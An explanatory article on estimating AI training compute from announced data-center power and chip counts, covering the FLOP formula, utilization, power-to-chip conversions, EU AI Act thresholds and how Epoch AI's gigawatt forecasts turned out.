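# From announced AI cluster capacity to projected training compute

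## Cluster capacity, training compute and the formula that links them

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to make one AI model. Few developers publish it, but they do announce, often years ahead, how large their next data centers will be, in gigawatts of electrical power or in numbers of chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware, estimates one such site, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, at about 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Projecting a future model's training compute from such figures requires multiplying several numbers, nearly all of which outsiders have to estimate.

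### What a training run is, and what a FLOP is

A large language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions. The series contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the process that sets them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network takes in a huge body of text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts each next token. After every batch of text, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve those predictions. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the second stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. The model makes attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to favor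 what scored well. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. It used to take a negligible share of total training compute, but that share is growing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

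A named model's final training run consists of the pretraining and post-training that produce the model. It excludes experiments, training data generation and abandoned runs, though these use many of the same chips.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP is a quantity, while FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. People often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPs" is used for both. Chips usually multiply and add in a single step, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring software counts this step as one operation while chip data sheets count it as two. Comparisons that ignore this difference can be off by a factor of two. The usual convention is to count two. Large totals are written here in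 scientific notation, so 3.4e26 means 3.4 × 10²⁶.

### Why people convert announcements into FLOP

One reason is forecasting. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By extending that trend, it projected around 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The first, xAI's Grok-3, appeared in February 2025. Announced clusters give a partly independent check on such projections, because chips need a building and power before anyone can train on them.

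Another reason is the law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which brings duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A lower threshold, 1e23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 1e25 FLOP, so they need an estimate before the run is over. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know this one to three weeks before the final pretraining begins.

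The right threshold is disputed. Erben and colleagues recommended moving it to 1e26, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to any update. In the United States, former White House AI adviser David Sacks objected on November 30 to a proposed cutoff of 1e25, arguing that the leading models use about a hundred times more training compute (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). That would put those models near 1e27.

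A common unit of computing capacity also helps people compare developers, whose different mixtures of chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon make chip counts nearly useless for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents capacity estimates in a common unit for five of the largest developers.

### The conversion formula

The formula is a plain product:

training compute = working chips × peak rate × MFU × goodput × run length in seconds × run share

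- *Working chips* are the AI chips in the pool under study (one site, or everything a developer can use) that have power and can take jobs. An announcement in gigawatts has to pass through several conversions before it yields this number.
- *Peak rate* is the FLOP/s on the chip's data sheet for the number format in use, that is, for the number of bits each number takes. It leaves out the higher figure that manufacturers print for "sparse" arithmetic, which applies only when a fixed share of the parameters are zero.
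- *MFU*, model FLOP utilization, is the FLOP/s that the model's own training arithmetic requires at the measured speed, divided by the peak rate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so MFU sits well below 1.
- *Goodput* is the fraction of the run's wall-clock time that produces progress the developer keeps. Crashes, restarts and work lost since the last saved copy all lower it.
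- *Run length* is the time from the start of the run to its end. A day has 86,400 seconds.
- *Run share* is the fraction of the pool that works on this one run while it lasts.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a shorter formula, which multiplies the number of chips, the duration, the peak performance and the average utilization. It omits run share because a provider already knows which chips worked on the run, and it omits goodput because the provider can average utilization over the whole duration. An outsider who starts from an announced cluster knows neither which chips worked on the run nor their average utilization, so the outsider's estimate needs both factors. However, if the utilization figure already averages over downtime, applying a goodput factor as well counts the same loss twice.

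If the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission advises applying the formula to each period separately and adding up the results. Operations on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers count equally. Operations repeated only to save memory need not count, which fits the definition of MFU above.

The legal total can include more than the compute used in the final training run. The Commission also counts compute spent on generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Compute spent on failed experiments does not count. Erben and colleagues would in principle have excluded synthetic data, because it can be used to train any number of models, but they concede that the Act's recital lists it. A model could therefore be below a threshold when only the final training run is counted, but above it under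 the Commission's method.

### A small example

For example, an H100 running in BF16, a 16-bit format, has a peak rate of 9.89e14 FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them have a combined peak of 9.89e19 FLOP/s. At an MFU of 40%, their useful speed is 3.96e19 FLOP/s. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so with goodput and run share both set to 1, it uses about 3.4e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP, a sixteenth of the example's total. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, 1.5 times the example's total.

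The Grok 4 comparison shows that two estimates of training compute can differ by about 50% even when they start from nearly the same chip-hours. The example uses 240 million chip-hours and Epoch AI gives 246 million H100-hours, so the gap between 3.4e26 and 5e26 FLOP must come from the speed per chip. Dividing Epoch AI's compute figure by its chip-hours gives about 5.6e14 FLOP/s per H100, or 57% of the chip's BF16 peak. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. Part of the run may have used a faster number format, or one of Epoch AI's two figures may be off, since both rely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI itself calls vague.

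Setting goodput and run share to 1 also raised the estimate. With a goodput of 0.9 and half the cluster on the run, both invented for illustration, the same hardware gives 1.5e26 FLOP. Because the formula multiplies its factors, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion, and errors in the same direction compound. Two factors that are each 1.5 times too high make the result 2.25 times too high. The Commission expects providers, who have the logs, to estimate compute to within 30%. Epoch AI, working from outside, allows a factor of 3 either way for estimates it calls "confident" and a factor of about 31 for those it calls "speculative". Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the hardware and duration are known only from secondhand reports.

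### Counting from the model instead of the hardware

There is an independent route to the same quantity, and it needs no chips at all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Researchers often write training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, adds 4 more because it involves two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass. One finds how the layer's parameters affect the error, and the other finds how the layer's inputs affect it, which is then used to do the same calculations for the layer before. One of the models in the European Commission's annex has 3.8 billion parameters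 and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 3.8e9 × 3.3e12, or 7.5e22 FLOP.

The rule omits some computation, mainly that of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The omission matters little at ordinary lengths. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple rule's 3.8e25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06e25.

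A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so N must count only the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. If a model activates a tenth of its parameters per token, using the total overstates the compute tenfold. In reinforcement learning, the full 6 FLOP per active parameter per token applies only to text the model learns from. Text it merely generates requires a forward pass, which is about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

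When a developer discloses enough, Epoch AI prefers this route because the hardware route usually requires guessing utilization. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two routes agreed to within a factor of two, even with some inputs guessed. Gigawatts are useful for unreleased models because outsiders seldom know N or D. Developers may treat architecture and dataset size as trade secrets. Hardware is harder to hide and, as Erben and colleagues note, the compute provider can sometimes confirm it.

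The details often stay private even after a model is released. In those cases, Epoch AI has inferred training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2 when tested on models whose compute was known. But a model that starts training next year has no benchmark scores and may not yet have a settled size. The data center meant for it is probably already under construction, so estimating compute from hardware is the practical method for forecasts.

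### The ceiling, the largest run and the largest released model

Much of the confusion in this area comes from mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another. One such question is how much compute a site could supply if all of it worked on one run. The answer is a ceiling, and it must include a time period, because otherwise it is only a rate. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated this ceiling for Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site. In December 2025 the site could supply the equivalent of 23 GPT-4 runs a month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At 2.1e25 FLOP each, 70 runs come to about 1.5e27 FLOP, three times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Lee expected another Microsoft site, Fairwater Wisconsin, to reach more than 225 GPT-4 runs a month by the end of 2027.

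The largest training run that anyone has actually carried out usually uses less compute than the hardware would permit, because developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. It can exceed the ceiling of any single site if a developer trains across several. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the largest run used, so Epoch AI can list Grok 4 only as the largest known run. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published charts of their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures, Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, and OpenAI's includes one. Loss does not translate directly into FLOP, so these may or may not be the largest runs to date, but they show that a list of released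 models leaves out some training runs.

The largest released model is the easiest of the three to look up, but it is a poor guide to the other two. It may not be the newest model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, and put its effort into post-training a smaller model instead. The largest training run may also never lead to a release.

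In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 1e26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. Some of these models had pushed the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to have used more. McCandlish's 1e26 and the 1e27 that Sacks had cited days earlier could therefore both be right, one for the typical release and the other for the largest. But a forecaster who took the 100-day ceiling of a site like Fairwater Atlanta as the training compute of a developer's next release would have overshot by a factor of fifteen or more for most of that year's Claude models.

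## From announced gigawatts to working chips

Companies announce data centers in gigawatts because electricity has become their scarcest input. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, an account of a large Meta data center, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) rank electricity as a tighter constraint than the supply of AI chips. An analyst can estimate the number of working chips by dividing the announced power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by everything else in the building. Most mistakes come from misreading what the gigawatts cover or counting chips that aren't switched on yet.

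### Questions to ask of an announcement

- Does the figure mean facility power or IT power? Facility power is the peak electrical power of the whole data center, cooling included. IT power is the part available to servers, storage and network equipment. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covered in late November 2026 had 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, so confusing the two changes the answer by about 30%.
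- Is the capacity planned or energized? Epoch AI warns that "gigawatt campus" announcements often refer to build-out targets. Companies can drop a target even after construction begins. OpenAI, for example, pulled out of an expansion of its campus in Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI.
- Which phase does it describe? DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) described the New Carlisle campus as fully operational in October 2025 and gave its eventual draw as 2.2 GW. Only seven of the 30 planned buildings were running, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts their IT power at 398 MW.
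- Which chip will it hold? In November 2026 New Carlisle had more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than the newer Nvidia chips at Abilene.
- Who will use it? SpaceXAI, the former xAI, owns the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists Anthropic as the user of all its computing capacity under an agreement from May 2026.
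- By what date? Chips that start work in December add nothing to a run that ended in November, and construction dates slip.

### From power to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects power and chips with two formulas:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. Companies usually publish an average PUE over months of operation, which tends to be lower than the peak because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. Dividing a site's peak facility power by such an average overestimates its IT power.

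Epoch AI puts average electricity use at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Dividing average use by a chip's peak power therefore gives too low a chip count. If the chip count is already correct, reducing it by 20–40% and then applying MFU and goodput partly counts the same idle time twice.

Server power per chip covers the chip itself and its share of the processors, memory and networking in the server. The factor of 1.14 accounts for the remaining IT equipment. Epoch AI based this factor on expert advice and an Nvidia reference design, and applies it to all chip types.

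Many sites installed Nvidia's GB200 chips in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 of them, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a server power of 1,833 watts per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 2,090 watts, so a gigawatt of IT power can run about 478,000 chips. If the gigawatt is facility power, 833 MW reaches the IT equipment at a peak PUE of 1.2, enough for 399,000 chips, and 714 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, enough for 342,000.

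Dividing a cluster's power by the power rating of the chip alone overestimates the number of chips. A GB200 draws at most 1,200 watts, so this method gives 833,000 chips per gigawatt. That is 1.74 times the correct number if the gigawatt is IT power, and more than twice the correct number if it is facility power. The name "GB200" can cause another error of a factor of two. Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a module containing two GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual term for Nvidia's AI chips), but in Epoch AI's experience, a source that mentions 50,000 GB200s usually means 50,000 GPUs.

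Other chips differ in how much power they need and how much computation they do with it. The table applies Epoch AI's figures to one gigawatt of IT power. The last column is in H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per GW | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 688,000 | 0.69 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 1,148,000 | 0.75 million |
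| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 478,000 | 1.21 million |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,216 W | 451,000 | 1.14 million |

A gigawatt of Trainium2 contains more than twice as many chips as a gigawatt of GB200s, but has less than two thirds of the computing capacity.

### How good the power estimates are

Companies often disclose neither their chips nor their power, so Epoch AI looks at the cooling equipment, which is hard to hide. Satellite images show the type of equipment, the number of units, and the number of fans on each unit. From these details, Epoch AI estimates how much heat the site can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and then calculates the IT power. For one Google building in Omaha, the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matches the capacity stated in a permit.

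The model works only if the analyst recognizes the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model does not cover them. For such sites, Epoch AI has to rely on permits, company statements and construction progress.

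Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it estimates at 1 GW, that range is 714 MW to 1.4 GW, or enough power for 342,000 to 670,000 GB200s.

A few sites have enough public data to test the figure of 2,090 watts. For Abilene, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 103 MW of IT power for a building with 50,000 GB200s, or 2,060 watts each. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, SpaceX's filing to go public reported about 110,000 GB200s and about 210 MW of "compute power", or 1,909 watts each. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers alone, since the numbers fit. Adding the usual 14% to get IT power gives 2,176 watts. Both sites are within about 4% of the standard figure, but the SpaceX filing shows that the megawatts a company reports can cover less than IT power.

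### Why Meta fits more chips into the same power

Ardestani and colleagues describe a Meta cluster of about 83,000 GB200s in a 150 MW data center. That works out to 1,807 watts per chip, or 553,000 chips per gigawatt, 16% more than Epoch AI's method would give. One reason is that Meta's engineers limited each chip to 960 watts, 80% of its maximum, when planning the site.

Their reasoning assumes a fixed supply of electricity, so power saved on one chip can run another. The best power cap is therefore the one that maximizes the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. A lower cap slows each chip surprisingly little, partly because some phases of training consist of waiting for memory or for data from other chips, and more power does not shorten the wait. A GB200's memory is as fast with a cap of 1,000 watts as with 1,200, though it is 15% slower at 800. Even pure arithmetic speeds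 up less than in proportion to power.

Before the chips arrived, the engineers simulated large pretraining runs at several power caps. At 1,000 watts, each chip used 17% less power but lost only 5% of its performance, and the output of the whole cluster rose by 9%. At 900 watts, each chip lost 12% of its performance and the cluster's gain shrank to 6%.

Meta chose a 960-watt cap, which gave the power budget room for 86,000 chips, compared with 74,000 at full power. That is 16% more chips, each about 4% slower, for a net performance gain of around 11%. Other constraints, such as the number of connections its network switches could handle, limited Meta to about 83,000. After measuring the power that a test workload drew, the engineers raised the cap to 1,020 watts and gained another 2–3% in performance. An estimate that uses Meta's higher chip count also needs to reduce the speed of each chip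 by a few percent.

How much denser Meta's cluster is depends on what the 150 MW includes. Ardestani and colleagues define the budget as IT power, and their description of the wiring supports this. The data center has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three main switchboards, for a total of 60 switchboards. Each switchboard can carry around 3 MW, including cooling, so the facility power would be about 180 MW. Meta used to assume 2.5 MW of IT power per switchboard, which gives a total of 150 MW.

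For this cluster, however, the engineers planned on 2.7 MW per switchboard, or 162 MW in total. That is 8% more than 150 MW, which matches the 8% "IT oversubscription" in their power plan, so the 150 MW does seem to be IT power, but only a nominal figure. Dividing 162 MW by 83,000 chips gives 1,952 watts per chip, or 512,000 chips per gigawatt, which is 7% above Epoch AI's figure instead of 16%. The switchboards also imply a peak PUE of roughly 1.2 under Meta's old assumption and 1.11 under the new one, so Epoch AI's default for hyperscalers looks reasonable, if slightly high for this site.

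Epoch AI's method gets this close to Meta's total partly because two differences offset each other. Meta budgeted 49.6 kilowatts for each rack of 36 chips, or 1,378 watts per chip, a quarter less than the 1,833 watts in Epoch AI's calculation. But only 118 of the 162 MW go to those racks. The rest is for the network, supporting servers, cooling racks inside the halls and an allowance for bringing the site into service. The total is therefore about 1.37 times the power of the racks, where Epoch AI would multiply by 1.14. Using Meta's lower rack power with Epoch AI's 1.14 would give a less accurate total than using Epoch AI's figures for both.

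Without evidence of a cap, 2,090 watts remains the better default for GB200s because Abilene and Colossus 2 are both close to it. Meta's cluster is a reason to allow for up to 16% more chips.

### Fleets with several kinds of chips

A developer's whole fleet is harder to convert than a single site, because it includes chips from several years. OpenAI has disclosed computing capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That 1.9 GW would amount to 2.3 million H100e if it powered only GB200s, or 1.3 million if it powered only H100s. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

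To estimate OpenAI's mix of chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year has the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay. It weights the mix by power. For example, if Nvidia sold a million chips that need 1,500 watts each and a million that need 1,000 watts each, and OpenAI added 100 MW, then 60 MW would go to the 1,500-watt chips and 40 MW to the others. The resulting estimate for the end of 2025 is about three chips from the H100's generation, called Hopper, for every two from the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200.

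The interval is wide because several inputs are uncertain. OpenAI did not specify whether it meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI assigns a 90% chance to IT power, since technology companies quote it more often and facility power would imply a surprisingly low total for OpenAI of just over 1 million H100e. The factor of 1.14 for additional IT equipment could plausibly range from 1.00 to 1.35. OpenAI also seems to round its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt.

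Epoch AI checked its estimate from power against OpenAI's cloud spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time suggests 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when power gives 384,000 H100e and spending gives 506,000, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

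The best available figure for Anthropic's power capacity comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon in unknown proportions, but raising the assumed share of power used by Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 20% to 80% lowers Epoch AI's central estimate of Anthropic's compute by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

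### The delay between sale and operation

Chips start running some time after Nvidia records their sale. In its model of OpenAI's fleet, Epoch AI puts this lag at 0.5 to 2 quarters, with a middle value of one quarter. It also assumes a one-quarter lag when it has to guess which chips a new data center contains.

The lag affects which chips are installed as well as how many. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. The longer they took to reach OpenAI's data centers, the more of the capacity added in 2025 must be older chips, which perform less computation per watt. Across the plausible range of lags, computing capacity per megawatt varies from 0.83 to 1.16 times the central value.

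### How five gigawatt forecasts turned out

Buildings and power supplies can take longer than the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) named five sites that would likely reach 1 GW during 2026. Epoch AI based these forecasts on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, so they had received more scrutiny than a press release, but all five sites still fell behind.

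The forecasts were for facility power, but Epoch AI's site pages now list IT power. Comparing the two directly would make the forecasts look worse than they were, because only New Carlisle exceeds 1,000 MW in Epoch AI's early November ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The table therefore converts IT power to facility power, using a peak PUE of 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites and 1.4 for the other two.

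| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated facility power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 0.75 GW in February, 1.09 GW from late March | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 0.69 GW in April, 1.32 GW from mid-June | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 0.39 GW in May, 0.76 GW from mid-June | Not there by late November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.57 GW at the end of August, 1.04 GW expected in July 2027 | 14 months |
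| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 0.87 GW in September, 1.15 GW from November | 4 months |

Some of these delays are less certain than they look because they depend on inferred dates. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI saw unfinished generators beside five buildings in February and inferred the March date from how long earlier buildings had taken.

Epoch AI bases its date for the jump in capacity at Colossus 2 on SpaceX's description of the site's next expansion and on calculations of how much cooling and electricity the site could supply by June. Even with the delay, the site went from cleared land to more than a gigawatt in under 16 months, compared with the 12 months xAI had projected. The site's present size is also uncertain, because Epoch AI lists its IT power as 946 MW on the site's page but 1,246 MW in an undated overview.

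Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville, Georgia, may be smaller than Epoch AI first thought. It was already a borderline case in the November forecast. Its IT power doubled to 636 MW in June, which would be only 0.89 GW of facility power even with a peak PUE of 1.4.

Prometheus, in Ohio, missed by the most, partly because Epoch AI had counted AI chips in five of the site's data centers and a tent-like building that did not hold them. An industry expert pointed out the error in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Removing those buildings cut the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

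A lack of electricity caused most of the remaining shortfall at Prometheus. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared drone video from the end of August in which four of six tents in one group were giving off heat. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished, and a count of completed roofs would have included them, but they were not connected to their gas power plants.

Epoch AI overestimated the Abilene site's capacity until April, when Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. In September, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around November 1, but Oracle has not confirmed this.

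Together, the five sites had about 4.2 GW of facility power at the end of July, when the forecasts implied at least 5 GW. They passed 5 GW around the start of November, about three months late. Epoch AI expects 80% of its operational dates to be right to within six months, and New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene were all within that margin. But the sites were all later than forecast, which is less surprising given that Epoch AI defines each milestone as the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached the threshold. Adding three or four months to such dates seems sensible when forecasting working chips, though five sites are a small sample.

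Analysts disagree about how common delays are. The analytics firm SynMax saw signs of possible delay at 40% of AI data center construction sites, Tom's Hardware reported. One OpenAI-linked project of 1.4 GW was due in the second half of 2026, but satellite images from early April showed six cleared plots and only one with signs of development. OpenAI replied that its build-out was on schedule. The research firm SemiAnalysis rejects the claim that half of the US capacity planned for 2026 is late. It attributes some of the apparent delays to speculative projects by newcomers whose dates were never realistic, and leaves such projects out of its forecasts. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about which announcements to count.

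### What a few months are worth

A delay of a few months matters because the largest sites are growing quickly. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, expecting a record four months too early means overestimating the largest site's capacity by about 50%. A six-month error gives an overestimate of about 80%, a factor of 1.8, which is more than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI allows for errors in power.

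Epoch AI's later corrections eliminated two of the records behind this trend, both set by Prometheus. The trend still holds without them. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and New Carlisle had 686,000 in March 2026, a doubling every 6.7 months.

Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A forecaster who extends the trend in gigawatts but assumes today's chips will therefore underestimate future computing capacity.

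Growth in power may also be about to slow. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027, roughly in line with the trend, but the three sites it expects to set records in 2028 have only about half the power the trend predicts. Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence of a slowdown, because there are only six past records.

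## Peak speed, and how much of it training achieves

Training speed is the number of working chips times the peak rate of each chip, which comes from a data sheet, times MFU, the fraction of the peak rate that training achieves. A chip has several peak rates, and a published MFU is calculated from only one of them, so an analyst who multiplies it by a different one can be off by a factor of two or four without noticing.

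### Number formats and peak rates

A chip can multiply numbers faster if they have fewer bits, because each multiplication needs less circuitry and moves less data. Large training runs use 16-bit numbers (BF16), 8-bit numbers (FP8), and sometimes 4-bit numbers (Nvidia's NVFP4).

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) derives the H100's peak rate from its design. The chip has 132 processors, each of which can perform 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle in BF16. Its peak is 989 TFLOP/s (a TFLOP is a trillion FLOP) at the top clock speed for this work, 1.83 billion cycles a second. Halving the number of bits per value doubles the rate. The table also covers newer chips, using figures from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* and NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72*. All figures are in TFLOP/s per chip and exclude the sparsity bonus.

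| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | no 4-bit hardware |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Chips with similar names can have different peak speeds. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives only 835 TFLOP/s in BF16 for the H100 NVL, a variant of the H100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s for the B200, a close relative of the GB200.

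Fewer bits also mean coarser numbers, so developers keep sensitive parts of a model in a higher precision even when most of the arithmetic is in FP8 or NVFP4. For such mixtures, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak rate by dividing the total FLOP by the sum of the times each format's share would take at that format's peak. If a GB200 performs 80% of its FLOP in NVFP4 and 20% in BF16, the two parts take equally long and the effective peak is 6,250 TFLOP/s, compared with 10,000 for NVFP4 alone.

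### The sparsity bonus

The "sparse" rates on Nvidia's data sheets are usually double the rates training can use. They apply only when two of every four neighboring parameters are zero, which lets the chip skip half of the multiplications. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference a recurring source of confusion.

NVIDIA's *Grace Blackwell GB200* lists 360,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 for a rack of 72 chips, or 5,000 per chip, which is twice the rate that training can use. Mistaking 5,000 for the usable BF16 rate is hard to spot because it is the correct rate for FP8. Another column lists 10,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 for the two-chip GB200 module, and anyone who takes this as the rate of a single chip overestimates the usable rate by a factor of four.

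Halving the printed sparse rate usually gives the dense rate, but the GB300 is an exception. Its rack has a 4-bit rate of 1,440,000 TFLOP/s sparse and 1,080,000 TFLOP/s dense, so halving the sparse rate would underestimate the dense rate by a third.

### What an H100-equivalent measures

An H100e is 1.979e15 FLOP/s, the H100's peak rate in FP8. Epoch AI chose an 8-bit rate because it believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. By this measure, a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e.

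To project training compute from "one million H100e", a forecaster has to assume which number format the run will use, and that choice alone can double the projection. At an MFU of 40% for 100 days, one million H100e supply 3.4e27 FLOP at the BF16 rate and 6.8e27 at the FP8 rate. If the chips are GB200s, they supply 1.4e28 at the NVFP4 rate. In practice, MFU falls as the peak rate rises, so much of this fourfold range comes from holding MFU at 40%.

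The unit also leaves out 4-bit arithmetic. A GB300 counts as no more H100e than a GB200, although its NVFP4 rate is 50% higher. That would matter if developers came to do most of their training in 4 bits.

### Model FLOP utilization

MaxText's *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source training library, shows how to calculate MFU from a run's measured speed:

MFU = FLOP per token × tokens per second per chip ÷ peak rate

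In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Nvidia's Yan, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, on GB200s in BF16. Each chip processed 3,298 tokens a second. The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 732 TFLOP/s, or 29% of the peak. Their more detailed count gives 857 TFLOP/s, or 34%.

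Different ways of counting the arithmetic can change MFU by a sixth, even at the same training speed. The difference often comes from attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. Each token needs to be compared only with earlier tokens, which is half of all possible pairs, but some software counts every pair, as MaxText did until it was corrected. This matters little for texts of 8,000 tokens, where attention makes up around 10% of the arithmetic. At 128,000 tokens, attention's share can reach 90%, and counting every pair then nearly doubles the total.

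Unlike MFU, hardware utilization counts the operations that a chip repeats to save memory. Developers often discard intermediate results in the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Pedersen and colleagues describe a video-generation model that trained on 256 GB200s with an MFU of 26%, while counters on the chips measured 34% utilization. They treated the 26% as an undercount, and adding the recomputed operations raised it to 33%. But 26% is the better number for estimating training compute.

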